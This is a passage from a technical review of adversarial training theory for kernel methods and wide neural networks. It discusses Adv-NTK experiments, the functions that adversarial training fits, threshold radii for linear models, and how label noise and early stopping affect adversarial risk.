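4. Move the parameters against the gradient of the squared loss on the attacked images, with the gradient scaled to unit length, and repeat from step 3.

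Fu and Wang tested Adv-NTK on 12,000 CIFAR-10 images, using 10,000 for the predictor and 2,000 for validation, with $\ell_\infty$ radii of 4/255 and 8/255. They compared it with two baselines that used all 12,000 images. The first was ordinary PGD adversarial training of finite networks for 20,000 steps. The fully connected networks were 512 neurons wide, and the convolutional ones had 256 channels. The second baseline was the plain kernel predictor, the limit of clean training at infinite width. The table gives robust test accuracy in per cent, averaged over three runs.

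| Network | Radius | Adversarial training | Plain kernel | Adv-NTK |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fully connected, 3 layers | 4/255 | 30.64 | 9.93 | 27.35 |
| Fully connected, 5 layers | 4/255 | 28.70 | 16.24 | 29.04 |
| Fully connected, 10 layers | 4/255 | 10.00 | 24.43 | 30.91 |
| Convolutional, 4 layers | 4/255 | 19.30 | 6.23 | 31.04 |
| Fully connected, 3 layers | 8/255 | 26.93 | 2.81 | 23.45 |
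| Fully connected, 5 layers | 8/255 | 21.05 | 4.74 | 21.90 |
| Fully connected, 10 layers | 8/255 | 10.00 | 10.04 | 20.21 |
| Convolutional, 4 layers | 8/255 | 10.39 | 1.68 | 25.57 |

These scores are only of historical interest. They were already low when the paper appeared. Rice and colleagues had reached 56.8% at the larger radius in 2020, using a stronger architecture and the whole training set.

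Adv-NTK clearly improves on the plain kernel predictor, but its advantage over adversarial training is harder to judge. The adversarially trained ten-layer network scored exactly 10.00%, the accuracy of a constant guess on ten equally common classes. Its training had failed, so beating it is little evidence for Adv-NTK. The two methods are about equal at five layers, and adversarial training wins at three. The same pattern is stronger on the house-number dataset SVHN. Adversarial training of fully connected networks stayed at 19.59% accuracy, the share of the most common digit, at every depth. Where it did work, for a four-layer convolutional network at radius 4/255, it reached 58.50%, against 31.74% for Adv-NTK.

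Fu and Wang also plotted robust accuracy during adversarial training. In most of the CIFAR-10 runs, it rose quickly and then slowly declined, and Adv-NTK matched or beat the network at the end of training but not at its peak. They suspect that finite networks gain extra robustness from their nonlinearity, which the linearised theory leaves out.

They take the results as support for the theory, but Adv-NTK never runs the adversarial flow. Instead, it tunes the clock readings on held-out attacked images, with more freedom than the theory allows. In the infinite-width formula, each example has one clock shared by all ten outputs, for a total of 10,000 clocks. Adv-NTK has a separate parameter for every example and output, 100,000 in total, and does not require them to be positive.

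The comparison also lacks a control for early stopping. On CIFAR-10, Adv-NTK takes 50 steps of length 0.1, so its parameters, which set the training time for each example, move a total distance of at most 5. With 100,000 parameters, the root-mean-square training time is at most 0.016, while the plain kernel predictor corresponds to infinite training time. If every training time were 0.016, training would have fitted less than half of any label pattern whose eigenvalue is below about 43. Adv-NTK is thus, in effect, a kernel predictor stopped very early. Hou and colleagues prove that clean kernel training can be optimally robust if it stops early, so much of the gain over the plain predictor may come from stopping early rather than from giving each example its own training time. Clean kernel training with one shared training time, tuned on the same attacked validation images, would separate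 the two effects, but Fu and Wang did not include that baseline.

Testing whether the effect fades would require training very wide networks adversarially for a long time and checking whether their predictions approach those of cleanly trained ones. The runs above give only weak evidence, and it is against fading. After 20,000 steps, more than 200 passes through the data, the adversarially trained five-layer network still had a robust accuracy of 28.70% at radius 4/255, compared with 16.24% for the clean kernel solution.

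## The shape of the function that adversarial training fits

Adversarial training returns to the clean solution in Fu and Wang's model, but it need not when the kernel functions move with the perturbations. Zhang and Li worked out which function it fits instead, for small perturbations and smooth kernels. This function fits the labels, as the minimum-norm interpolant does, but it can be flatter than the interpolant at the training points and steeper between them.

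### A penalty on slopes at the data

Zhang and Li add a ridge penalty, which charges for the squared RKHS norm, to the robust loss:

$$\min_f\;\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\max_{\|\delta_i\|\le\epsilon}\big(y_i-f(x_i+\delta_i)\big)^2+\lambda\|f\|^2.$$

The analysis covers the minimiser rather than the training path, in the limit where $\epsilon$ and $\lambda$ go to zero together. The ridge penalty acts much like early stopping, with a smaller $\lambda$ corresponding to longer training.

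For a small radius and a clean error $r_i=f(x_i)-y_i$, the worst squared error at $x_i$ is about

$$\big(|r_i|+\epsilon\|\nabla f(x_i)\|\big)^2=r_i^2+2\epsilon\,|r_i|\,\|\nabla f(x_i)\|+\epsilon^2\|\nabla f(x_i)\|^2.$$

The middle term decides whether the function fits the labels. A small error $r_i$ costs an amount proportional to $\epsilon|r_i|$. By allowing that error, the function can reduce its slopes and its norm, but this saves only an amount proportional to $(\epsilon^2+\lambda)|r_i|$. If $\epsilon$ is small and $\lambda$ is much smaller than $\epsilon$, the error costs more than it saves, so the minimiser of this approximate loss fits every label exactly. The first two terms then vanish. Dividing what remains by $\epsilon^2$ leaves

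$$\min_f\;\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\|\nabla f(x_i)\|^2+\kappa\|f\|^2\quad\text{subject to } f(x_i)=y_i,\qquad \kappa=\frac{\lambda}{\epsilon^2}.$$

The radius and the ridge penalty matter only through their ratio $\kappa$.

### The correction to kernel regression

Let $f_0$ be the minimum-norm interpolant and write $f=f_0+h$, where $h$ is zero at every training point. Such an $h$ is orthogonal to $f_0$, so $\|f\|^2=\|f_0\|^2+\|h\|^2$. Let $S$ be the operator for which $\langle f,Sf\rangle$ is the average squared slope at the training points, and let $P$ project onto the functions that vanish at all of them. Setting the derivative with respect to $h$ to zero gives $PS(f_0+h)+\kappa h=0$, so

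$$h=-(PSP+\kappa I)^{-1}PSf_0.$$

Because of the minus sign, the correction opposes the slopes of $f_0$ at the data. The correction has a plus sign in Zhang and Li's theorem, but a minus sign in the lemma used to prove it.

| Size of $\lambda$ | Ratio $\kappa$ | Fitted function |
| --- | --- | --- |
| well above $\epsilon^2$, well below $\epsilon$ | large | the minimum-norm interpolant $f_0$ |
| comparable to $\epsilon^2$ | moderate | $f_0$ with smaller slopes at the data |
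| well below $\epsilon^2$, well above $\epsilon^{2.5}$ | small | the smallest-norm function with the right label and zero gradient at every training point |

The flat solution exists if the kernel functions at the training points and all their first partial derivatives are linearly independent. The function can then meet all $n(1+d)$ conditions at once, one value and $d$ partial derivatives for each training point.

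The lower limit $\epsilon^{2.5}$ on $\lambda$ comes from the linear approximation, which changes the solution by order $\epsilon^{2.5}/\lambda$. Zhang and Li conjecture that an even smaller $\lambda$ also flattens higher derivatives. A $k$-th derivative changes the output across the ball by order $\epsilon^k$, which adds about $\epsilon^{2k}$ to the loss. This added loss outweighs the ridge penalty once $\lambda$ is far below $\epsilon^{2k}$.

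Zhang and Li also show that random noise has nearly the same effect as an attack. If training adds random perturbations of length $\epsilon$ to the inputs, the loss again contains a penalty on the squared slope at the data. This penalty is $d$ times weaker because a random direction in $d$ dimensions has an average squared component of $1/d$ along the gradient. They expect the match to fail for $\ell_\infty$ attacks, where the penalty is the square of the sum of the absolute partial derivatives, so the solution is no longer a linear function of $f_0$.

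### Flat at the data, steep between

If two points are a distance $h$ apart and their labels differ by $D$, a straight line between them has slope $D/h$. A function that is flat at both points must still climb by $D$, so its average slope is also $D/h$, and it must be steeper than that somewhere between them. The cubic $D(3s^2-2s^3)$, where $s$ runs from 0 to 1 between the points, is flat at both ends and reaches a slope of $1.5D/h$ halfway.

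In Zhang and Li's proof for a smooth kernel and two points, the flat solution approaches this cubic as the points get closer together. The cubic is not the exact solution for a neural tangent kernel.

The ordinary interpolant is not a straight line either, which leaves room for a moderate slope penalty to help. Consider the Gaussian kernel $e^{-(x-x')^2/2}$ with training points at 0 and 1 and labels 1 and 2. Solving the constrained problem exactly for different ratios gives:

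| $\kappa=\lambda/\epsilon^2$ | Slope at $x=0$ | Slope at $x=1$ | Steepest slope between | $\lVert f\rVert^2$ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ∞ (ordinary) | 1.34 | 0.20 | 1.36 | 4.1 |
| 1 | 1.16 | 0.34 | 1.24 | 4.2 |
| 0.3 | 0.94 | 0.45 | 1.19 | 4.5 |
| 0.1 | 0.70 | 0.46 | 1.23 | 5.7 |
| 0.01 | 0.20 | 0.17 | 1.45 | 15.5 |
| 0 (flat) | 0 | 0 | 1.56 | 23.2 |

The ordinary interpolant bends, so it climbs too fast on the left and too slowly on the right. A moderate penalty first straightens it, which increases the norm only slightly. Flattening both ends while keeping the labels increases the norm far more and makes the middle steeper. The least steep function therefore lies between the two limits.

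### Regularised and unregularised fits

Zhang and Li compare the fits by their error on clean test points and by their Lipschitz constant, the largest gradient length anywhere in the domain. A small Lipschitz constant limits how much any small perturbation can change the output. They prove three results, all for a sufficiently small $\epsilon$.

For two nearby points and a straight-line target, the ranking matches the table above. A well-chosen $\lambda$ of order $\epsilon^2$ gives a lower error and a smaller Lipschitz constant than ordinary kernel regression. A much larger $\lambda$ matches ordinary regression, and a much smaller one is worse than it by more than a tenth on both measures. If the points are a distance $r$ apart, the norm of the under-regularised fit is larger than that of the well-regularised fit by a factor of order $1/r^2$.

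A similar ranking provably holds for a quadratic kernel with perpendicular inputs, where the Lipschitz constant of the under-regularised fit can exceed that of the well-regularised one by a factor that grows like $\sqrt n$.

For general smooth kernels and many random training points, they prove only that too little regularisation makes the function steeper than the ordinary interpolant, not that good regularisation beats ordinary regression.

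None of these results needs label noise. The harm comes from forcing the function to be flat at points where the target slopes.

In simulations with noise-augmented inputs and smooth synthetic targets, error and Lipschitz constant both fell as $\lambda$ rose from zero, reached a minimum at a $\lambda$ of order $\epsilon^2$, and then rose. Ordinary regression had no such minimum. Results on pairs of handwritten digits, with 100 training images per pair, did not fit the theory as well:

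| Digits | Error, ordinary | Error, augmented, smallest $\lambda$ | Error, augmented, best $\lambda$ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 and 7 | 0.215 | 0.162 | 0.160 |
| 3 and 4 | 0.149 | 0.097 | 0.097 |
| 1 and 6 | 0.089 | 0.069 | 0.061 |

Here augmentation helped even with almost no ridge penalty, and it cut the Lipschitz constant for the digits 2 and 7 from 5.8 to 3.3. Zhang and Li suspect numerical problems. Another possible explanation is that all images of the same digit share a label, so a function that is flat at the data is close to the truth, whereas the theorems for two points and for the quadratic kernel assume a target that slopes everywhere.

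Their one test of adversarial training itself used the synthetic data and no ridge penalty, with an attacker who picked the worst of a fixed set of random perturbations. Of the checkpoints they report, the one at 1,000 steps of gradient descent had the lowest error and the smallest Lipschitz constant. By 30,000 steps, the error had risen by 11% and the Lipschitz constant by 24%. This resembles robust overfitting, although the error was measured on clean inputs and rose only modestly.

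### Linear regression and the threshold radius

A linear model $f(x)=w\cdot x$ has the same gradient $w$ everywhere, so its average squared slope at the data is $\|w\|^2$, the ridge penalty. It cannot be flat at the data and still fit non-zero labels. In the formula for the correction, $S$ is the identity and $PSf_0=Pf_0=0$, so the correction is zero at every ratio $\kappa$.

The theory for small radii therefore predicts the minimum-norm interpolant. Ribeiro and colleagues (2023) prove that, with more features than data points and linearly independent training inputs, this interpolant minimises the robust loss if and only if the radius is at most a threshold $\bar\epsilon$. The result requires neither a ridge penalty nor a limit.

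The threshold follows from a short calculation for $\ell_2$ attacks. Write the interpolant as $w=\sum_ic_ix_i$ and move the prediction at each $x_i$ away from its label by a small $r_i$. The smallest norm that fits the new values changes by $\sum_ic_ir_i/\|w\|$. To first order, the robust loss $\tfrac12\sum_i(|r_i|+\epsilon\|w\|)^2$ changes by

$$\epsilon\|w\|\sum_{i=1}^n\Big(|r_i|+\frac{n\epsilon\,c_i}{\|w\|}\,r_i\Big).$$

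This is never negative if $n\epsilon|c_i|\le\|w\|$ for every $i$, which gives

$$\bar\epsilon=\frac{\|w\|}{n\max_i|c_i|}.$$

In the earlier two-point example, the inputs are a distance 1 apart, the coefficients are $4/3$ and $-2/3$, and the squared norm is $4/3$. The threshold is therefore $\sqrt3/4\approx0.43$, and adversarial training gives the clean solution at every radius up to that value. Ribeiro and colleagues prove that the zero function is optimal once the radius reaches $\|\sum_iy_ix_i\|/\sum_i|y_i|$, which is 1 in this example. Between the two thresholds, training shrinks the weights but not to zero.

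Adversarial training abruptly starts to interpolate the data when the radius falls to the threshold, because its loss has a kink at zero error, whereas ridge regression interpolates only in the limit $\lambda\to0$. In simulations with 60 data points and 200 features, the training error dropped sharply at the predicted radius.

The same theorem covers other attacks. For an $\ell_\infty$ attack, training at a small radius returns the interpolant with the smallest sum of absolute weights, and many of its weights tend to be zero. On a wheat-breeding dataset with 1,000 genetic features, this interpolant predicted much worse than adversarial training with a tuned radius. The gap mostly closed as the number of features grew to 16,000.

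The threshold grew relative to the typical size of an input as the number of features per data point increased, in every kind of data tested. The interpolant of a larger model therefore solves adversarial training at a larger relative radius. The best training radius sometimes differed from the radius of the attack at test time.

### Perturbing features instead of inputs

The linear argument carries over to kernels if the attacker moves the feature vector $K(\cdot,x_i)$ by up to $\rho$ instead of moving the input. Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) train on the resulting worst-case loss:

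$$\min_f\;\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\big(|y_i-f(x_i)|+\rho\|f\|\big)^2.$$

This is the linear robust loss with $\|f\|$ in place of $\|w\|$, so the same calculation gives the threshold. For any $\rho$ up to $\|f_0\|/(n\max_i|c_i|)$, where the $c_i$ are now the kernel coefficients, the solution is the ordinary minimum-norm interpolant. The flat solution never appears because the loss penalizes the norm of the whole function, not its slopes at the data.

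The objective is an upper bound on the robust loss for every input perturbation that moves the feature vector by at most $\rho$. For the kernel $e^{-\gamma\|x-x'\|^2}$, the squared feature distance is $2-2e^{-\gamma\|x-x'\|^2}$, so the bound covers input perturbations up to length

$$\sqrt{\frac1\gamma\log\frac{2}{2-\rho^2}}.$$

The table of radii in the paper has $\rho$ where this formula has $\rho^2$, which overstates the protection. With $\gamma=1/2$ and $\rho=0.1$, the feature radius covers input perturbations up to length 0.10, not 0.32. Rougher kernels are harder to protect: for $e^{-\|x-x'\|}$, the same $\rho$ covers perturbations only up to 0.005. For this kernel and the tangent kernel of a ReLU network, the distance between features grows like the square root of the distance between inputs when that distance is small. A guarantee for a small input radius therefore requires a much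 larger feature radius and a heavier penalty on the norm.

The authors solve the problem by repeated kernel ridge regression. Each round gives example $i$ a weight $w_i$ and uses a common ridge penalty $\lambda$, both computed from the previous fit:

$$w_i=1+\frac{\rho\|f\|}{|r_i|},\qquad \lambda=\rho^2+\frac{\rho}{\|f\|}\cdot\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n|r_i|.$$

The weights have the same form as the clock speeds in the fixed-radius version of Fu and Wang's model. The method adapts to noise because noisy labels leave larger errors, which raise the effective ridge penalty $\lambda$ even though $\rho$ stays fixed.

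Suppose the labels are a function $f^*$ of norm $R$ plus noise of size $\sigma$. If feature-space adversarial training uses a radius $\rho$ proportional to $1/\sqrt n$, its average squared error relative to $f^*$ at the training inputs is at most of order $\sigma R/\sqrt n$. Ridge regression has the same bound if $\lambda$ is proportional to $\sigma/(R\sqrt n)$, but setting $\lambda$ this way requires knowing the noise level. If $\lambda$ is instead proportional to $1/\sqrt n$, the bound becomes $(\sigma^2+R^2)/\sqrt n$, which is about ten times larger for $R=1$ and $\sigma=0.1$, ignoring constants. In practice, one can choose $\lambda$ by cross-validation. On clean benchmark data, feature-space adversarial training with its default radius did at least as well as cross-validated ridge regression.

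The trained models were also attacked on Abalone, a dataset for predicting the age of shellfish from physical measurements. The scores are $R^2$, the share of variance explained, and a negative score means the model does worse than always predicting the mean.

| Training method | No attack | $\ell_2$ attack, 0.1 | $\ell_\infty$ attack, 0.1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ridge regression, cross-validated | 0.57 | 0.26 | −0.16 |
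| Feature space, default radius | 0.57 | 0.39 | 0.13 |
| Feature space, $\rho=0.01$ | 0.56 | 0.40 | 0.18 |
| Feature space, $\rho=0.1$ | 0.38 | 0.35 | 0.30 |
| Input space, $\ell_2$ | 0.57 | 0.27 | −0.14 |
| Input space, $\ell_\infty$ | 0.57 | 0.27 | −0.11 |

Feature-space training gave much more robustness than training on perturbed inputs, even against attacks on the inputs. This is surprising because input-space training minimises the loss under the same attack used in the test. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest that the feature-space problem is easier to optimise. The input-space models may also have been trained at a smaller radius than the test attack, since the text gives a radius of 0.05 and the results table gives 0.1. Zhang and Li's analysis offers a third explanation, that input-space training without a ridge penalty makes the function steep between the data points. The experiment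 does not distinguish between these explanations.

How much robustness adversarial training can add also depends on the kernel. In *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines*, Yadav, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) fitted classifiers with Gaussian and Laplacian kernels to clean data, choosing the settings by clean accuracy alone. These classifiers had up to 40 percentage points more robust accuracy than networks trained on clean data, with nearly equal clean accuracy, and on some datasets they came close to adversarially trained networks. The tangent kernels in Fu and Wang's experiments did far worse on CIFAR-10, so the ordinary kernel solution can be either fairly robust or very fragile. Yadav and colleagues also propose an approximate form of input-space training that uses the kernel's derivatives, and report that it makes kernel classifiers more robust.

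### Why the limits differ

The analyses differ in what the attack moves and in which quantities go to their limits first.

| Analysis | What the attack changes | Limits taken | Final function |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fu and Wang | only the size of each error | input dimension and width, then training time | minimum-norm interpolant |
| Ribeiro and colleagues (2023) | the input of a linear model | none: exact minimiser at a fixed $\epsilon$ | minimum-norm interpolant up to a threshold, then smaller weights, then zero |
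| Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) | the feature vector, in any direction | none: exact minimiser at a fixed $\rho$ | minimum-norm interpolant up to a threshold, then a smaller norm |
| Zhang and Li | the input of a smooth kernel method | $\epsilon$ and $\lambda$ to zero together | set by $\lambda/\epsilon^2$, from the minimum-norm interpolant to the flat solution |

Training time can replace the ridge penalty in Zhang and Li's analysis. Once the function fits the labels, the linearised adversarial flow no longer changes its values at the training points, but shrinks its slopes there at a rate proportional to $\epsilon^2$. If $\epsilon$ goes to zero at a fixed training time, the network follows the same path as in clean training. If training continues for much longer than $1/\epsilon^2$, the slopes at the data disappear.

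In the Gaussian example with $\epsilon=0.1$, the function fits the labels within about 10 units of time and is then close to the ordinary interpolant, with a steepest slope of 1.36. Over the next 150 units, the flow straightens the bend, which lowers the steepest slope to about 1.17. The slope then rises as the ends flatten, passes 1.36 again at about $t=1{,}200$, and approaches 1.56. Stopping early therefore gives the least steep function, even though the labels contain no noise.

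This account and Fu and Wang's predict different behaviour on the training set. In Fu and Wang's linearised model, a network trained for long enough approaches the clean solution, which is vulnerable to a fixed-radius attack even at the training points, so the robust training loss should eventually rise. In Zhang and Li's analysis, the function stays flat at the training points and gets worse only between them. Robust training loss fell in Rice and colleagues' experiments, which fits Zhang and Li's account better.

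Flatness around the training points makes the function steeper between them, by an amount that depends on the smoothness of the kernel. For the kernel $e^{-|x-x'|}$ in one dimension, the squared norm is half the integral of $f'^2+f^2$, and functions in its RKHS may have corners. A function can therefore be constant across both perturbation balls and climb in a straight line between them, with slope $D/(h-2\epsilon)$. With $h=1$ and $\epsilon=0.01$, that is only 2% steeper than the straight line between the training points, whereas the smooth cubic is 50% steeper however small the radius. For rough kernels, including the ReLU tangent kernel, the extra steepness should therefore be small when the radius is small compared with the distance between training points with different labels.

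## Generalisation: noise, early stopping and network size

In Zhang and Li's theorems, the learned function can become steep between training points even when every label is exact. Noisy labels are another source of vulnerability. With clean training, meaning training on unperturbed inputs, a wide network that fits noisy labels exactly is much easier to attack than the same network stopped early. Adversarial training therefore needs to do better than clean training with early stopping.

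### The best possible adversarial risk

Hou and colleagues study training inputs $x_1,\dots,x_n$ spread over the unit cube $[0,1]^d$, with labels $y_i=f^*(x_i)+\xi_i$. Here $f^*$ is the true function and the $\xi_i$ are independent noise with mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma$. They measure a learned function $\hat f$ by its adversarial risk,

$$R_A(\hat f)=\mathbb E\Big[\sup_{\|x'-x\|_2\le\epsilon}\big(\hat f(x')-f^*(x)\big)^2\Big],$$

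where the average runs over the training data and a new input $x$. The attacker moves the input to $x'$, but the target remains the true value at $x$. At $\epsilon=0$ this is the ordinary squared error.

They then ask how small the risk can be for the hardest $f^*$ of a given smoothness. The smoothness $s$ is, roughly, the number of derivatives of $f^*$ with a finite mean square, and it need not be a whole number. Up to constant factors, the best possible risk is

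$$\epsilon^{2\min(1,s)}+n^{-2s/(2s+d)}.$$

The term in $n$ is the usual error from learning from a finite sample. The term in $\epsilon$ is the error from the attack, and more data does not reduce it. If $f^*$ slopes everywhere, any function close to it must slope too, so its output changes by an amount proportional to $\epsilon$ within the ball. With $d=1$, $s=1$ and 1,000 examples, the sampling term is 0.01, and the attack term is smaller for any radius below 0.1.

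### Early stopping attains the rate

Clean gradient flow reaches this rate if it stops at the right time. The kernel is the tangent kernel of a deep ReLU network with a mirrored start, whose RKHS contains the functions of smoothness $(d+1)/2$. For a true function of smoothness $s>d/2$ and a loss averaged over the examples, Hou and colleagues stop at

$$t^*=n^{(d+1)/(2s+d)}.$$

The proof splits the adversarial error into the clean error at $x$ and the change in $\hat f$ between $x$ and $x'$. Earlier work had already shown that the clean error is optimal at $t^*$. At that time the norm of $\hat f$ is also still bounded, and a bounded norm limits the change. In one dimension with $s=1$, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

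$$|\hat f(x')-\hat f(x)|^2\le\epsilon\int_{x-\epsilon}^{x+\epsilon}\hat f'(u)^2\,du.$$

When we average over $x$, each point $u$ contributes only for $x$ in an interval of length at most $2\epsilon$, so for uniform inputs the average change is at most $2\epsilon^2\int\hat f'(u)^2\,du$.

The stopping time does not depend on $\epsilon$, so the same network has the optimal rate at every radius. No training method can beat this rate across all functions of the given smoothness, so adversarial training could improve only the constant in front of it, though that constant can still matter a great deal in practice.

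Choosing $t^*$ requires knowing $s$. Hou and colleagues also construct a kernel ridge estimator that adapts to an unknown $s$, but its guarantee is worse by a factor of $(\log n)^5$, which is about 16,000 for 1,000 examples.

### Spikes at noisy labels

If training continues, the network approaches the minimum-norm interpolant $f_\infty$, which passes through every noisy label. Hou and colleagues prove that when the noise is Gaussian, $f^*$ is bounded and $n\epsilon^d$ grows without limit,

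$$R_A(f_\infty)\ge D\log(n\epsilon^d),$$

where $D$ is a positive constant that depends on $d$, $\sigma$ and the bound on $f^*$. Up to a constant, $n\epsilon^d$ is the number of training points within reach of a typical test input.

The attacker only has to move the test input onto the training point with the largest noise. If $f^*$ barely changes within the ball, the squared error there is the squared noise. The more training points are within reach, the larger the worst noise among them:

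| Training points within reach | Expected largest squared noise |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | 1.0 $\sigma^2$ |
| 10 | 3.8 $\sigma^2$ |
| 100 | 7.7 $\sigma^2$ |
| 1,000 | 11.9 $\sigma^2$ |

This argument assumes only that the function fits the labels, so neither minimum norm nor a small clean error ensures that the function is robust. Haas and colleagues (2023) added a very narrow peak to the tangent kernel, so that the interpolant follows a smooth function except in tiny neighbourhoods of the training points. Its clean error goes to zero as the training set grows, but Hou and colleagues prove that its adversarial risk still grows like $\log(n\epsilon^d)$.

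They also prove that the harm occurs at finite times, for all $t>n^{1+6/d}$. This threshold is very late in low dimensions. For 100 points in one dimension it is $10^{14}$, whereas the optimal stopping time for $s=1$ is about 22. The theorems do not cover the times in between.

Hou and colleagues computed the exact kernel solution over time for three regression problems: a sine curve in one dimension, the sine of the average of five inputs, and a diabetes dataset with ten variables. The two synthetic problems had label noise of standard deviation 0.3, and the attack radii were 0, 0.02 and 0.05. In every case the risk first fell and then rose. It rose drastically on the one-dimensional problem and levelled off at a high value on the other two.

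The lower bound cannot explain the rise in five dimensions. A five-dimensional ball of radius 0.05 fills less than two millionths of the cube, so it would take about 600,000 training points to put one within that radius of a typical test input. With a few hundred points, an attacker can almost never reach a training point. The rise must come from the shape of the function around and between the noisy points.

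Hou and colleagues also trained a one-hidden-layer ReLU network with 100,000 neurons on ten points in one dimension. When training was stopped early, the network followed the true curve smoothly. By the end of training it had sharp peaks at the noisy training points, and its adversarial risk had again fallen and then risen. Averaging predictions over randomly perturbed copies of the input, after trimming the extremes, kept the risk stable on the one-dimensional problem but worked poorly on the other two problems.

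### How close a fit is too close

The same argument extends to functions that only nearly fit the labels. *On damage of interpolation to adversarial robustness in regression* (Peng and Yang, 2026) finds the lowest adversarial risk that any method can guarantee if its error at each training point is at most $\delta$. This risk has one term that is absent for unrestricted methods. The term is the average over test inputs of the largest $(|\xi_i|-\delta)^2$ among training points within the attack's reach, counting only points whose label noise $|\xi_i|$ exceeds $\delta$.

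The result depends on how $\delta$ compares with $\sigma\sqrt{\log n}$. Even the true function differs from the noisiest label by about $\sigma\sqrt{2\log n}$, which is $3.7\sigma$ for 1,000 examples. If a method is allowed errors somewhat larger than this on the training labels, its rate is no worse. If its errors must stay within a fixed multiple of $\sigma$, it has to fit some of the noise, which adds a term of order $n\epsilon^d$ as long as $n\epsilon^d$ is small. Once $n\epsilon^d$ is of order 1, the risk no longer goes to zero, and for larger values it grows like $\log(n\epsilon^d)$.

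With one input dimension, one derivative and 1,000 examples, an attack begins to worsen the optimal rate at a radius of about 0.1. For methods that fit the labels closely, the rate begins to worsen at a radius of about 0.00001.

Peng and Yang show that their bound is tight by taking a good estimator and changing its values only at the training points. A new input almost never coincides with a training point, so the clean error stays the same, but an attacker can look for those points. They tested the idea on 80 simulated one-dimensional examples with noise of variance 0.5. The base estimator was local polynomial regression, which fits a polynomial to the data near each input. The table gives the median squared error for one of their three target functions.

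| Method | Fit to the labels | No attack | Radius 0.05 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Local polynomial regression | not forced | 0.072 | 0.158 |
| The same, changed at training points | within 0.91 | 0.072 | 0.203 |
| The same, changed at training points | within 0.3 | 0.072 | 0.489 |
| Local polynomial with a singular kernel | exact | 0.093 | 0.827 |
| Nearest neighbour | exact | 0.534 | 0.959 |
| ReLU network with the smallest weights | exact | 0.823 | 2.639 |

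More data can make an interpolating method less robust, because more noisy training points then lie within a fixed radius of a given input. Peng and Yang call this the curse of sample size. They tested another target function with a radius of 0.1, increasing the number of examples from 80 to 300. The error of ordinary local polynomial regression fell from 0.191 to 0.121, while the error of the singular-kernel version, which interpolates, rose from 1.233 to 2.246.

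They also trained a network with three hidden layers to predict cars' fuel consumption from their weight and horsepower. Between epochs 30 and 1,000, the clean error rose by 14%, from 0.595 to 0.681, while the error under attack at radius 0.1 more than doubled, from 1.313 to 3.042. Results varied widely across data splits. The median error under attack was lowest at epoch 20 and the median clean error at epoch 30, so in this example the best stopping point for robustness was slightly earlier. The rate in Hou and colleagues' theorem is too coarse to show such a difference.

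Peng and Yang conclude from their bound that overparameterised networks fundamentally cannot be robust. Their conclusion applies only to networks that fit noisy labels to within a fixed multiple of the noise, and only where an attacker can reach training points. The second condition is harder to meet in higher dimensions, since the critical radius $n^{-1/d}$ for 1,000 points is 0.001 in one dimension and 0.5 in ten. Zhang, Plevrakis and colleagues found that very few CIFAR-10 images are close to any other training image, so an attacker can rarely move a test image onto a training image.

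### What label noise implies for adversarial training

Neither Hou and colleagues nor Peng and Yang analyse adversarial training, so its behaviour under label noise has to be inferred, and the result depends on whether the perturbation balls around the training points overlap.

Suppose $k$ balls share a point $z$ and touch no other balls. Each of the $k$ examples has a worst-case loss of at least $\tfrac12(f(z)-y_i)^2$, because $z$ is one of its allowed perturbations. The sum of these lower bounds is smallest when $f(z)$ is the average of the $k$ labels, and a function that equals this average on all $k$ balls attains that minimum. Every minimiser must therefore equal the average at $z$, where the noise has variance $\sigma^2/k$ instead of $\sigma^2$. So when the data are dense relative to the radius, which is where the logarithmic bound for interpolants applies, adversarial training cannot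 interpolate and averages out the noise instead.

If the balls are disjoint, the ReLU tangent kernel can drive the robust training loss to zero, as an earlier section explained. The function then equals the noisy label $y_i$ across the ball around $x_i$, so each narrow spike becomes a plateau of radius $\epsilon$. An attacker with the same radius can push any test input within $2\epsilon$ of $x_i$ onto the plateau, but could reach the narrowest possible spike only from within $\epsilon$. In $d$ dimensions, the plateau's vulnerable region is therefore $2^d$ times as large. On this reasoning, fitting noisy labels could do more harm in adversarial training than in clean training, and early stopping would matter more.

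Images are closer to the disjoint case, but this does not show that label noise causes robust overfitting on them. Benchmark labels are mostly correct, so the noise would have to include whatever the network cannot predict about a label from other images. Fitting noise is also not always harmful. In *Benign Overfitting in Adversarially Robust Linear Classification*, Chen, Cao and Gu (2021) prove that adversarially trained linear classifiers can fit noisy labels and still have nearly optimal clean and adversarial risk if the perturbations are moderate.

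### Noise spread over many directions

In high dimensions, a model can fit noise with almost no effect on its clean predictions. Hao and Zhang (2024), in *The Surprising Harmfulness of Benign Overfitting for Adversarial Robustness*, show that such a model can still be extremely vulnerable to adversarial perturbations. They study linear regression with more features than examples, in the benign overfitting regime, where the minimum-norm interpolant fits noisy labels but its clean error still goes to zero.

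For example, suppose a few directions of the input carry the signal and 10,000 others have a variance of only 0.001 each. The part of an input in these weak directions has a squared length of about 10, and the weak parts of two different inputs are nearly perpendicular. With 100 examples, the model can fit each noise value $\xi_i$ by adding $\xi_i/10$ times the weak part of $x_i$ to its weights. The added weights have a squared length of about $100\sigma^2/10=10\sigma^2$. The weak part of a new input is nearly perpendicular to the added weights, so its clean error grows by only about $0.1\sigma$. But an attacker can change the prediction by $\sigma$ by moving the input 0.32 along the added weights, a tenth of the length of its weak part.

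Hao and Zhang prove that in this regime the adversarial risk goes to infinity at any fixed radius, unless the noise is very small. They extend the result to a two-layer ReLU network in the kernel regime, when the input dimension is much larger than the number of examples and the width is much larger than the square of the dimension. The extension concerns extremely large samples, because one term in its bound on the clean error is of order $\sigma^2/n^{1/8}$, which takes $10^8$ examples to fall to a tenth of $\sigma^2$. Hou and colleagues add that the extension's assumptions about the true function effectively reduce the network to a linear model.

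The abstract also claims that, under suitable conditions, no ridge penalty can make both risks small, but the theorem is weaker. It shows that if a ridge penalty keeps the adversarial risk bounded, the ratio of the ridge estimator's clean risk to the interpolant's goes to infinity as the data grow. Since the interpolant's clean risk goes to zero, the ridge estimator's could too, only more slowly.

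Adversarial training at a small radius would not fix this problem. If the labels in the example are pure noise, the minimum-norm interpolant remains the solution up to Ribeiro and colleagues' threshold radius of about 0.11. Training at a radius of 0.1 would therefore leave all the fitted noise in place, while training at 0.32 would shrink the weights.

### Interpolation without noise

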